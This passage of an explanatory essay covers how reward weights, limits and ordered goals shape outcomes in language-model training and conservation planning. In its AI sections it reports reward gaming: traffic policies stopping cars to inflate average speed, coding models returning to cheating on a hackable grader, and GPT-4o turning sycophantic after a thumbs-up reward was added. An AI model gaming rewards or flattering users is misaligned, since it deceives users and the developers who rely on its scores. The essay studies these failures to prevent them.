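| Fidelity | 0.663 | 0.728 | 0.684 | 0.702 |

The Llama model trained on equal weights scores higher in every row, even though the other model was trained on that row's objective. When invalid diagrams count as −1, the gap for syntax widens, with 0.81 for the equal-weights model and 0.32 for the other. The syntax-heavy objective still gave good diagrams higher scores, but the model trained on it did not learn to produce them.

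Rombach and colleagues call this *policy collapse*, meaning that training settles on a narrow range of poor outputs. They offer two explanations. Their algorithm, a relative of GRPO, samples four diagrams for each description and learns from the differences between their rewards. They argue that if one term dominates the reward and the four diagrams score almost the same on it, the signal becomes noisy and the model drifts. They also argue that all three terms depend on the structure of the same diagram, so giving one too much weight can damage the structure that the others depend on.

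The argument about noise is incomplete. If all four diagrams had exactly the same syntax score, syntax would not affect the comparison. Readability and fidelity would still count equally, as they do with equal weights, and normalization would remove the difference in scale. Both sets of weights would then train the model in the same way. The syntax weight can cause drift only if the diagrams differ slightly on syntax and those small differences push the model in a bad direction. Measuring each term's spread during training would test this.

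Chance is another possible explanation. Rombach and colleagues trained Llama on two versions of the equal-weight reward that were mathematically identical but coded separately. Its syntax score was 0.926 with one and 0.869 with the other. Without the preliminary training on example diagrams, the scores were 0.664 and 0.839, respectively. However, only 39 of the 105 diagrams behind the higher score were valid, compared with 88 behind the lower one.

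The run that scored 0.664 had almost the same readability (0.885 against 0.884) and fidelity (0.546 against 0.551) as the syntax-heavy run. Equal weights can therefore lead to the same collapse, so the weights alone don't determine whether it happens.

The study's significance tests can't rule out chance either. They compare finished models on the same descriptions, which shows that those models differ. To show that the weights caused the difference, Rombach and colleagues would have needed to train several models at each weighting. They recommend equal weights as a default, but acknowledge that an imbalance milder than 3:1:1 might not have failed.

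Removing the penalty for invalid diagrams had a large effect on Qwen. Trained with a penalty of −1 and equal weights, it scored 0.888 for syntax and 0.923 for readability. Trained with no penalty, it produced nearly the same simple template for every description and scored 0.750 for syntax and 0.964 for readability. When both models are scored using the reward without the penalty, they nearly tie, at 0.76 for the model trained with the penalty, which produced varied diagrams, and 0.75 for the one that repeated the template. When two such different policies have almost the same total reward, a small change in the objective, or luck in training, could determine which one the model learns.

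### Letting the weights change during training

Rombach and colleagues suggest that future work adjust the weights as training proceeds. Lu and colleagues had already tried two ways of doing this.

Their simpler method keeps the developer's weights but changes the size of the reward. After each step, it tests the model and checks whether the outcome adds to the Pareto-optimal outcomes found so far. It measures the addition by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that the set matches or beats. With two terms, this is an area. If the only outcome so far is (0.8, 0.5), the area is 0.40, and a new outcome of (0.7, 0.7) adds 0.14. The method then multiplies the next rewards by

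0.5 + 1.5 tanh(0.14) ≈ 0.71.

If the new outcome adds nothing, the multiplier is 0.5. A larger multiplier makes the model learn faster from a step, but it doesn't change the balance between terms. With GRPO, it should have little effect even on speed, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any multiplier that all the answers share. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 at one weighting, fell from 0.832 to 0.825 at another, and rose from 0.837 to 0.840 at the last. These changes may be mostly chance.

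The more elaborate method does change the balance. It starts from equal weights and updates each one by

wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(ηIᵢ/μ),

then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Iᵢ is the dot product of term i's gradient (the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to improve that term) with the sum of all the terms' gradients. The constants η and μ control the speed. A term gains weight if it still has a strong effect on the model and if improving it also helps the other terms.

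In the experiment, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. With GRPO, the final accuracy was 0.836, about the same as with fixed weights, but answers averaged 650 tokens instead of 831 to 861. Answers became shorter even though conciseness lost weight. The model learned conciseness quickly, so it may not have needed much pressure to keep its answers short.

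The drawback is that the formula doesn't take anyone's preferences into account. Like SA-MRPO, it could also reduce the weight on a safety term before all the failures were eliminated.

### When a stronger optimizer causes the flip

The result can also reverse when the weights stay the same. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies of increasing size on each faulty reward and scored them on the true reward.

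| Fault in the reward | Example | Cases | Policy did badly on the true reward | Sudden shift as policies grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Penalty for changing lanes too small | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing measure | Average speed used instead of commute time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measured in too few places | Speed monitored only near a merge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled cars joining a motorway. The true reward included short commutes, but the faulty reward used average speed instead. Small policies learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then kept moving quickly, so average speed rose even though the stopped cars made no progress. Stopping had always scored higher under the faulty reward, but the small policies hadn't found it.

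The table's results, in which wrong weights seem fairly harmless, depend on how Pan and colleagues strengthened the optimizer. They counted the misweighted Atari reward as harmless because larger policies did no worse on the true reward. But when they trained a policy for longer on the same misweighted reward, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Nine cases are also too few to estimate how often each type of fault causes harm.

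A positive correlation between the faulty and true rewards offered little protection, since the two were still positively correlated in most of the cases where policies exploited the faulty reward, even late in training. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector they tested did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

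*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. Suppose a developer gives helpfulness and safety weights of 0.5 each, but the right weight for helpfulness could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, with safety getting the rest. If each pair of weights is drawn as an arrow on a graph, the arrow for equal weights is about 22° from the arrow at either end of this range.

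Early in training, the model may improve on both helpfulness and safety, which is progress under all the weights considered here. Later, it may be able to gain 3 points of helpfulness only by giving up 2 points of safety. With equal weights, that step raises the weighted total by 0.5. The total would rise by 1.5 if the right weights are 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and fall by 0.5 if they are 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety.

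In this simplified version, a step is safe under the whole range of weights if its angle to the equal-weight arrow is less than 68° (90° − 22°). The angle here is 79°, so a cautious developer would stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule based on this principle and acknowledges that stopping early can sacrifice true reward. Most of the possible true rewards would usually keep rising past the stopping point. The rule requires a limit on how wrong the objective could be. Interviews about weights can provide that limit, but they don't help if the objective leaves out a term that nobody thought of.

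The difficulty of the training tasks can also cause a flip. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on coding problems in a setup that deliberately let them earn full credit without solving the problem. The models first tried to cheat and failed, then attempted honest solutions, and finally returned to cheating and succeeded. This happened with all five random seeds.

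Wu and Tang concluded that the models returned to cheating because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, one model kept solving honestly, but the other still went back to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count at each step, both models returned to cheating sooner. A reward that seems safe on easy problems may therefore fail on hard ones, even if its weights stay the same.

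### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT became sycophantic in April 2025 after an update to its GPT-4o model added a reward. Adding a reward reduces the effective weight of the existing ones, even if their nominal weights stay the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the main reward has a weight of 1, the flattering answer has the higher total once the weight on ratings exceeds 0.5.

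This mechanism is consistent with OpenAI's early May 2025 assessment that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal. But those changes also involved memory and fresher data, so the ratings may not be the whole explanation. The news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes the weakening specifically to how OpenAI implemented the ratings reward.

According to the same summary, OpenAI's automated evaluations did not detect the sycophancy. The company told its testers to focus on tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but users in live comparisons liked it, and the company launched it. Like the new reward, those comparisons largely measured whether users liked an answer, so they were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

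### A test plan

1. **Measure the noise.** Train at the current weights at least three times with different random seeds, keeping everything else the same. Llama's two equal-weight syntax scores, 0.926 and 0.869, imply a standard deviation of about 0.04, though two runs give only a rough estimate. With three runs at each of two weightings, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 0.04 × √(2/3), or about 0.03. A difference of 0.02 could easily be chance, while one of 0.26 almost certainly wouldn't be.
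2. **Train at the extremes.** Train one model on each term alone, in a contained test environment if the omitted terms include safety. Terms whose models behave alike probably don't need a fine sweep.
3. **Screen cheaply, then train.** Use blends or a weight-conditioned policy to decide where to look. Follow up with full training runs across the range of weights that stakeholders would defend, spaced by ratios such as 1:4, 1:2, 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1.
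4. **Keep the scores separate.** Record every term, the share of invalid outputs, and some measures that are not in the objective. Averages can hide a model that gives nearly the same answer to every prompt, so someone should also read a sample of the outputs.
5. **Score every model under every set of weights.** This needs no further training. If a model loses on its own objective by more than the noise, its training run missed a better policy, and the developer should repeat the run before concluding anything about the weights.
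6. **Look between neighbouring weights that give different results.** If the difference is larger than the noise and each model wins on its own objective, train at a weight between them.
7. **Strengthen the optimizer.** Train the preferred setting for longer, with a smaller KL penalty and with a larger model if the budget allows. Stop if the reward keeps rising while the outside measures fall.
8. **Agree in advance on what would block a release.** Include specific tests for known failures such as sycophancy, and decide how much a tester's vague unease should count against good user ratings.

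The developer should retest after adding or replacing a reward, even if the change looked harmless on its own. A breakpoint can also move with a new starting model, a larger model, longer training, harder tasks, or a different algorithm or learning-rate schedule. New tools can move it too, since they may let the system carry out a strategy that it couldn't before.

A retest can be smaller than the original sweep. Three runs at the current weights and three on each side would show whether a small change in the weights would now flip the outcome. If the results differ from the earlier ones by more than the noise, the developer should repeat the full sweep, because the old breakpoints may no longer apply.

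## Replacing a plain weighted sum

If the outcome still flips within the range of weights that stakeholders would defend, choosing the weights more carefully won't help much. Planners and developers can instead change how the objective combines its terms. They can give each term diminishing returns, set minimums, or rank the terms and state how much of one they would give up for the next.

### Diminishing returns

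In a weighted sum, raising a habitat score from 9 to 10 adds as much as raising it from 2 to 3. A high score on one term can therefore make up for a low score on another, which is why the coastal agency gets plan A (10, 2) or plan C (2, 10) but never plan B (5.5, 5.5). If the agency takes the square root of each score before weighting it, going from 2 to 3 adds 0.32 and going from 9 to 10 adds 0.16. With equal weights, B now scores 2.35 and the other two plans score 2.29.

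With a stronger curve, B is preferred across a wider range of weights. The last column of the table covers a different case, in which an agency can split a budget between two habitats in any proportion and each dollar protects the same area of either.

| Function applied to each score | Habitat weights at which B is best | Budget split if one weight is double the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | everything to one habitat |
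| Square root | 0.467 to 0.533 | 4 to 1 |
| Fourth root | 0.419 to 0.581 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Logarithm | 0.371 to 0.629 | 2 to 1 |
| −1/score | 0.205 to 0.795 | 1.4 to 1 |

With a plain sum and weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the agency spends its whole budget on the first habitat. If a curve with diminishing returns is applied to each habitat's score, each extra dollar spent on a habitat is worth less than the one before, so the agency spends on both until the last dollar is worth the same on each. For scores raised to a power p below 1, each habitat's share is proportional to w^(1/(1 − p)). With logarithms, the shares are proportional to the weights themselves, so a habitat with a weight of 0.51 gets 51% of the money.

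Breakpoints remain when the options are separate plans. With logarithms, the outcome moves from C to B at a weight of 0.371 and from B to A at 0.629, so no score changes by more than 4.5 points at either breakpoint, compared with 8 before.

### Benefit functions in Zonation

Conservation planners have used such curves for years. *The value of biodiversity in reserve selection* (Arponen et al., 2005) describes a general version in which a *benefit function* converts the amount of each species in a plan into a value. A straight line gives a plain weighted sum, a curve that flattens gives diminishing returns, and a single step gives a target.

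Even Zonation's simplest rule, which is based on the share of each species' remaining distribution in a cell, is nonlinear in coverage. For small cells, it is the same as valuing each species by the logarithm of its coverage, because losing 1% of what remains lowers the logarithm by about 0.01 however much remains. Another rule, the additive benefit function, takes the fourth root of each species' coverage by default, so a hectare lost after a species has lost 90% of its distribution counts 5.6 times as much as one lost at the start. Zonation's 2014 manual treats the choice between rules as a choice between different views of what conservation should achieve.

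In *Continental‐wide prioritization of protected areas to address global and habitat‐specific goals*, Xu, Pavón‐Jordán and colleagues (2026) used the fourth-root rule to rank land in 41 European countries for 435 breeding birds. They weighted species from 1 to 4 by conservation status, then repeated the ranking with weights based on the Red List and with no weights. The results stayed broadly the same. Switching to rules that focus on the species with the most to lose changed the map more.

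This is what we'd expect from the table, but it doesn't prove that the curve made the map stable. The weights varied little, hundreds of overlapping species would stabilize any ranking, and there was no plain weighted sum for comparison.

The fourth root also didn't prevent low coverage for species that take a lot of land to protect. Forest birds are spread thinly over large areas, and the top 10% of land held only 18% of their populations on average, compared with 45% to 52% for birds of tundra, Mediterranean and coastal habitats.

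### What a curve depends on

Unlike a weighted sum, a curve applied to the scores makes the result depend on where the scale starts. If the agency relabelled its scale of 0 to 10 as 10 to 20, the logarithm would favour B only for weights between 0.499 and 0.501, so using it would make almost no difference. Zero on the scale therefore has to correspond to something real, such as no habitat at all.

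Curves make the choice of units less important, however. Recording a term in units a hundred times smaller multiplies its effective weight by 100 in a plain sum, by 10 with square roots and by about 3 with fourth roots, and has no effect with logarithms. But a logarithm makes a score of zero infinitely bad, which may be right for a species' only population but unreasonable for a scenic view.

AI developers also have to decide whether to apply the curve to each response or to the policy's average scores. Suppose A, B and C are three possible responses, the weights are equal, and the objective uses logarithms. If the developer applies the curve to each response, B scores 1.70 and an even mix of A and C scores 1.50, so training favours B. If the developer applies it to the averages, the mix scores 1.79 because it averages 6 on both terms, so training favours the mix and users would get one extreme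 or the other.

### Minimum limits

A limit rules out every option that scores below a stated level on a term. If the coastal agency requires at least 5 on both terms, only B qualifies, whatever the weights. If it requires 5.6, no plan qualifies, so limits have breakpoints too.

The agency could also set a minimum for habitat alone and then choose the plan with the highest income.

| Minimum habitat score | Chosen plan | Income score |
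|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | C | 10 |
| Above 2, up to 5.5 | B | 5.5 |
| Above 5.5, up to 10 | A | 2 |
| Above 10 | none | |

This method can find any Pareto-optimal option, including those that no weights select. For every term but one, the planner sets the minimum at the option's score on that term, then maximizes the remaining term. Any option that scored higher on the remaining term would also at least match the first option on all the others, which is impossible if the first option is Pareto-optimal.

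### The weight hidden in a limit

A limit usually implies a price on nature, even when it is meant to avoid setting one. Suppose that protecting h hectares of reef costs fishers h²/100 thousand dollars a year. Protecting the required minimum of 50 hectares would cost them $25,000 a year, and one more hectare would add about $1,000. This added cost is the limit's *shadow price*, the rate at which the rest of the objective gets worse as the limit tightens. An agency that had no limit but valued each hectare at $1,000 a year would also protect 50 hectares.

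With a minimum of 80 hectares, the shadow price is $1,600 per hectare. An agency unwilling to pay that much should reconsider the minimum. If the best plan would have met the minimum anyway, the shadow price is zero. Plan B has no equivalent weight because it is unsupported.

Justus, Fuller and Sarkar (2008), in *Influence of Representation Targets on the Total Area of Conservation-Area Networks*, measured something close to a shadow price for 12 datasets from Korea, Mexico, Québec, Queensland and West Virginia. They raised the target for every feature from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 points and recorded how much land each plan needed. In most of the datasets, each step added about the same amount of land, so there was no obvious place to stop. For 2,348 plant species in Queensland, however, targets up to about 50% needed little extra land, and higher ones needed much more.

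Justus and colleagues propose setting the target at the top of such a cheap stretch. This is a sensible way to spend money, but it has the same weakness as Cohon's weight. The cheap stretch depends on how the species are distributed, so a planner can't use it to work out how much habitat those species need to survive.

### Targets against average coverage

In *Evaluating trade-offs between species targets and average coverage in spatial conservation planning*, Cavalcante, Kujala and colleagues (2025) measured how much average coverage is lost by meeting species targets. For each of five datasets, they used prioritizr to find the smallest area that met a target for every species. They then ranked the same landscape with Zonation, giving every species a weight of 1, and selected the top-ranked land until it covered the same area. The table gives the average share of a species' distribution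 that each plan covered when the target was 30%.

| Dataset | Species | Ranking | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies of Borneo | 77 | 38% | 33% |
| European trees | 67 | 43% | 34% |
| Boreal birds | 96 | 48% | 32% |
| Deep-water corals | 586 | 88% | 52% |
| Land mammals | 5,608 | 80% | 40% |

Across all datasets and target levels, ranking covered 71% of a species' distribution on average, compared with 40% for targets. But mammals make up 87% of the species in that average. If each dataset counts equally, the figures are 54% and 36%.

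Only the targets guaranteed a minimum for every species. The ranking covered many species well, partly by giving up coverage of others that were expensive to protect. But it tended to do better for species with small ranges, which planners often worry about most.

The comparison is slightly biased against targets, because the minimum set problem minimizes area and doesn't count coverage beyond the targets. A planner who wants both guaranteed coverage for each species and a high average can require a modest minimum for every species and then maximize average coverage within the budget. Cavalcante and colleagues point out that Zonation can also include targets in its ranking.

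Targets can also be impractical. Cavalcante and colleagues tried requiring 100% of the distribution for species with the smallest ranges, and for some datasets the solver had to select every planning unit. They settled on targets that fell from 95% for the smallest range to 20% for the largest. They also cite earlier work in which small changes in targets substantially altered the plan. Planners often set targets arbitrarily because they lack data, so they should vary targets in tests as they vary weights.

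### Ordered goals with a tolerance

Some people find it easier to rank their goals than to weigh them. The planner can optimize the most important goal first, then the next most important without giving up any of the first, and so on. This method can give absurd results if followed strictly. For example, if habitat came first, plan A would beat a plan that scored 9.99 on habitat and 9 on income.

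A *tolerance* fixes this by stating how much of the higher-priority goal people would give up to improve the next one. With habitat first, the coastal agency gets A if the tolerance is below 45%, B from 45% to just under 80%, and C at 80% or above. A tolerance sets a limit relative to the best achievable score, so at least one option always meets it.

The Tasmanian tutorial for prioritizr applies this to the same problem as the weight sweep, optimizing cost first and boundary length second. A tolerance of 100% allows the plan to cost up to twice as much as the cheapest one.

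| Tolerance on cost | Cost | Boundary (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 377 | 2,636 |
| 50% | 564 | 2,241 |
| 100% | 757 | 2,137 |
| 200% | 1,141 | 2,014 |
| 300% | 1,518 | 1,858 |
| 350% | 1,680 | 1,899 |
| 400% | 1,867 | 1,834 |

Costs rise steadily because the tolerance controls them directly, whereas one step in the weight sweep quadrupled the cost from 2,392 to 9,738. The tolerances stop below that range, so the results don't show whether any plans fall between those two costs. But a planner who had ruled out spending more than five times the minimum could not have received the plan costing 9,738.

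The plans found by setting a cost tolerance were no better than those from the weighted sum. At a weight of 395, the weighted sum gave a plan with a cost of 1,794 and a boundary of 1,769 km, both lower than for the plan at a tolerance of 400%. That plan was within the cost allowed at 400%, so an exact solver would have found it or a more compact one. The boundary also gets longer when the tolerance rises from 300% to 350%, which should be impossible. The tutorial attributes such unevenness to the 10% optimality gap.

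A percentage is still easier to set than a weight. The weight sweep needed a round of trial runs first, because nobody can tell in advance whether 395 is a large weight. An agency's finance officer can probably say whether the agency could afford to spend 50% more on a compact reserve.

The results can then help people choose a tolerance. Raising it from 0% to 50% cost 0.47 for each kilometre of boundary removed, while raising it from 50% to 100% cost 1.85. If the agency thinks 1.85 per kilometre is too much, it can stop at 50%.

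The effect of a percentage tolerance depends on what the planner counts as cost. The tutorial sets the cost of existing reserves to zero, so the tolerance applies only to spending on new land. If it had counted their cost, a tolerance of 50% would have allowed much more new spending. With their cost set to zero, though, the same tolerance would allow no new spending if existing reserves already met every target, because the cheapest plan would cost nothing.

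The tutorial also tries a *reference-point* method, which compares each term with its best and worst possible values and looks for a plan that does equally well on all of them. It needed no weight or tolerance and produced the plan costing 463 that the weight sweep missed. That plan is good value but not obviously balanced, since its cost is only 1% of the way from the best to the worst value in the weight sweep, while its boundary is 66% of the way. The balance this method finds depends on the best and worst values used, so a planner should check them before treating it as neutral.

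### Limits in language-model training

Two papers from 2023 applied limits to language models trained on human feedback. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the point at which a higher reward no longer meant a better answer, then trained the policy to reach that point without going far past it. *Safe RLHF* trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with the harm score called the cost. The policy then maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit τ.

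Training enforces the limit with a multiplier, λ, on the cost. After each round of updates, a typical method sets

λ ← max[0, λ + η(average cost − τ)],

where η controls the speed. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy meets it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes the combined reward as

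Σₖ wₖRₖ + Σⱼ λⱼRⱼ,

where the first sum covers the ordinary terms and the second covers those with limits. The multipliers are weights that the training process sets for itself. Unlike the dynamic weighting that Lu and colleagues tried, they follow a level that someone has chosen.

*Safe RLHF* compared its adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights at or below 0.5, and those at or above 5, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the multiplier.

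It isn't clear why. With a KL penalty and exact optimization, the best policy under a limit on average cost is also the best policy for some fixed weight, the limit's shadow price. The right weight may have been between those tested, or changing the multiplier may have helped the policy learn. Either way, limits on averages don't have the advantage that limits have in reserve selection, where they can find plans that no weights select.

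A required average score can still be much easier to adjust than a fixed weight. Suppose response A scores 10 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, response C scores the reverse, the starting policy gives both equally often, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.01. If the developer requires an average safety score of 6, the policy gives A half the time. Raising the requirement to 7 increases A's share to 62.5%. To get the same change by adjusting a fixed safety weight, the developer would have to raise the weight from 1 to 1.0006. Raising it to 1.01 would make A's share almost 100%.

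The example also shows a weakness of limiting expected cost, since the policy meets the limit while giving the unsafe response 37.5% of the time. A few very harmful responses can be offset in the average by many harmless ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarizes later methods that use stricter conditions. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD (2026) compares whole distributions of cost. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the trained model unchanged and manages the trade-off while the model generates its answer.

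Somebody still has to choose the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) tested several limits and found, as expected, that looser ones made the model more helpful and less harmless. The researchers chose 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off. That number is on a cost model's arbitrary scale, so outsiders would find it no easier to judge than a weight. A limit such as "at most one harmful answer in 1,000" would be easier to discuss, if the developer could measure it reliably.

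The multiplier can also respond too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that tanh, a smooth function commonly used to keep multipliers between −1 and 1, left them high for too long after the policy had met its limits. The researchers replaced tanh with a simple cut-off at −1 and 1.

### An ordered method for robots

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) provides the most direct AI evidence on lexicographic preferences, which rank goals in a strict order. Jia and How adjusted the movements planned by trained robot policies without retraining them. One test used a simulated delivery robot that can't climb high kerbs and should keep off lawns where possible. A fixed weight can get this order wrong. If the penalty is 10 for a high kerb and 1 for each metre of lawn, the robot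 will cross 5 metres of lawn to avoid the kerb, but it will try to climb the kerb to avoid 15 metres of lawn.

Their method starts with the change that would most reduce the lower-priority cost. If that change wouldn't reduce the higher-priority cost fast enough, the method adds the smallest correction that would. Of the adjusted routes, it first keeps those within a small tolerance of the best on kerbs and other obstacles. From those, it keeps the routes within a tolerance of the best on lawns.

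The robot attempted 60 deliveries with each method, and Jia and How repeated the whole set three times. The weighted-sum column covers the three best settings from a preliminary search of 12.

| Average per set of 60 | No adjustment | Weighted sum | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful deliveries | 44.3 | 49.7 to 51.0 | 56.0 |
| Failures at high steps | 12.0 | 5.7 to 8.3 | 2.0 |
| Metres of lawn per delivery | 9.2 | 6.3 to 6.8 | 2.6 |
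| Metres driven per delivery | 27.2 | 27.4 to 27.7 | 36.9 |

The ordered method did better on both goals, but the robot drove about a third farther. The method also planned only a short way ahead, and in three of the 180 deliveries it kept the robot on locally acceptable ground that led to a dead end.

The ordered method and a tuned weighted sum performed about equally well on a set of household tasks for a robot arm. Jia and How had expected this because the costs varied less from task to task, so one weight could suit them all.

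They then tested how much tuning each method needed. A robot arm had to move a rod between six obstacles along a requested route. The next table shows how often the arm succeeded as they increased the step size, which controls how much each adjustment changes the planned movement.

| Setting | Step size 8 | Step size 16 | Step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, same setting throughout | 100% | 100% | 75% |
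| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 96% | 93% | 73% |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 100% | 93% | 56% |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 89% | 77% | 53% |

The best fixed weight was 1 at the smallest step size and 0.1 at the largest. The ordered method matched or beat the best fixed weight at every step size, although its success rate also fell at the largest. Jia and How don't claim a significant advantage in average success here, but the ordered method didn't need retuning when the step size changed.

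In tests that varied each method's own setting at a single step size, the ordered method succeeded every time for any value from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum did so only at a weight of 1. The ordered method's setting sets how fast the obstacle cost should fall, and raising it beyond what is needed has little effect. Raising the weighted sum's fixed weight keeps pushing the rod away from the obstacles, even when the requested route runs between them.

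In a small simulation with walls and a lawn, the chosen path never hit a wall when the weights were 30 on walls and 3 on the lawn. When the lawn weight rose to 10, the path entered a wall in 189 of 200 trials. The ordered method's paths hit no walls and crossed about as much lawn as those chosen with the best safe weights.

### Matching the repair to the failure

Diminishing returns are useful when a weighted sum keeps producing extreme outcomes, people would prefer a balance, and more of each term is always better. This requires scores with a meaningful zero. Diminishing returns don't guarantee a minimum for any term, so they are a poor way to protect a species' last population or prevent a dangerous answer.

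A limit is better than a weight when some level of an objective is unacceptable, perhaps because a law forbids it. The planner should calculate the limit's shadow price and show it to the people who chose the limit. In AI training, the developer also has to decide whether the limit applies to an average or to every response.

Ordered goals suit cases where people agree on what comes first but the size of the costs varies from case to case, as with the delivery robot. They also suit a planner with a clear sense of what the agency can afford. The order has to reflect a real priority, because a low-ranked goal may get almost nothing if the tolerance is small.

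None of these changes can make up for a missing term or a misleading measure. A policy can satisfy a limit on harm by exploiting the model that scores harm, and applying a curve to a faulty reward does not correct it. These changes also cannot fix a poor search, as the Tasmanian results show.

Each repair also adds a number that needs testing, whether an exponent, a limit or a tolerance. Suppose the coastal agency requires a habitat score of at least 5.5, which plan B meets exactly. If a new survey lowers plan B's habitat score to 5.4, the agency gets plan A instead, and the income score falls from 5.5 to 2.

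## Choosing a result that holds across many weights

After interviews and tests, a planner may still know only that a weight lies somewhere in a range. The planner can then look for an option that does tolerably well at every weight in that range.

An option's *worst-case value* is the lowest total it gets at any weight in the range, and a cautious planner picks the option whose worst-case value is highest. *Regret* is how far an option's total falls short of the best total available at the same weight. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the planner picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

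The original coastal plans A, B and C scored (10, 2), (5.5, 5.5) and (2, 10) on habitat and income. If the habitat weight w could be anything from 0 to 1, A's largest regret is 8, because at w = 0 it scores 2 and C scores 10. C's largest regret is also 8, at w = 1. B scores 5.5 at every weight and the best total never exceeds 10, so B's largest regret is 4.5.

| Range of w | Lowest total: A | B | C | Largest regret: A | B | C |
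|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

B is the best option under both rules in the first two rows, although it is not optimal at any single weight. In the third row, where the range is narrower, A and C tie for best, ahead of B. The ranking changes when the range is about 0.44 to 0.56.

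The plans and their scores are the same in every row, so choosing the range of weights is a judgement that can decide the outcome, just as choosing a single weight can. An agency that calls its plan robust should state the range it used. It can set the range by asking each stakeholder for the lowest and highest weights they would defend. It should also report how much narrower or wider the range would have to be to change which plan is chosen.

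The two rules lead to different choices in the last row. B has the highest worst-case value, but it would give up 2.1 points if w turned out to be 0.7, while A would give up at most 1.6. An agency that must avoid a very low total might prefer B, and one that expects criticism for missing a better plan might prefer A.

### The ends of the range decide

A plan's regret at weight w is V(w), the best total at that weight, minus the plan's own total. V is convex and the plan's total is a straight line in w, so the regret is convex. A convex function reaches its maximum over an interval at one of the ends, so the planner can find the largest regret between w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 by checking only those two weights. With more than two terms, the planner checks the corners of the region of allowed weights.

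This makes minimax regret practical even when there are too many plans to list. The planner solves the ordinary problem once at each corner, then asks the solver for the plan that minimizes r, subject to

V(wᶜ) − Σₖ wₖᶜtₖ(x) ≤ r for every corner c.

Unlike a weighted sum, this problem can return an unsupported plan such as B.

But it also means that the most extreme weights in the range determine the answer, even if nobody holds them. When the range covers every possible weight, a plan's worst-case value is its lowest score on any term. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives this result for policies. Suppose the agency finds a plan D that scores 5.4 on habitat and 10 on income. D beats B unless habitat gets more than 97.8% of the weight. Yet B wins under both rules, because its lowest total is 5.5 against D's 5.4 and its largest regret is 4.5 against D's 4.6. If the agency limits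 w to between 0.1 and 0.9, D wins under both.

A less strict test averages a plan's scores under the weights where it does worst. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 500 sets of weights at random, scores a policy under each, and averages the lowest 10% of the scores. If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, D scores about 5.63 on this test and B scores 5.5, so the planner would choose D. A single extreme weight can't decide the choice, but the planner has to justify the 10% cutoff and the way the weights are drawn.

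Another weakness of regret is that it depends on which other plans are on the list. With w ranging from 0.4 to 0.7, A has the smallest maximum regret. If someone proposes a plan scoring (3.5, 10), A's maximum regret rises to 2.2, B's stays at 2.1, and the new plan's is 2.15. The agency would then switch from A to B because of a plan it doesn't choose. Worst-case value avoids this because each plan's lowest total depends only on that plan.

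### Keeping several good plans

A planner can compare several good plans before choosing one. An exact solver can search for other plans within, say, 10% of the best total, and Marxan's repeated runs already produce alternatives. If the coastal compromise scored (7, 7), it would be the best plan only for weights from 0.375 to 0.625, but it would be within 10% of the best from 0.28 to 0.72. Stakeholders whose weights differ but fall within that wider range could all accept it, and each would give up at most 10% of the best total under their own weights.

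*Core concepts of spatial prioritisation in systematic conservation planning*, a review, points out that such alternatives help in negotiations and can satisfy goals that stakeholders haven't made public. For example, if two plans score almost equally, the agency can choose the one that avoids a burial ground that nobody was willing to mark on a map.

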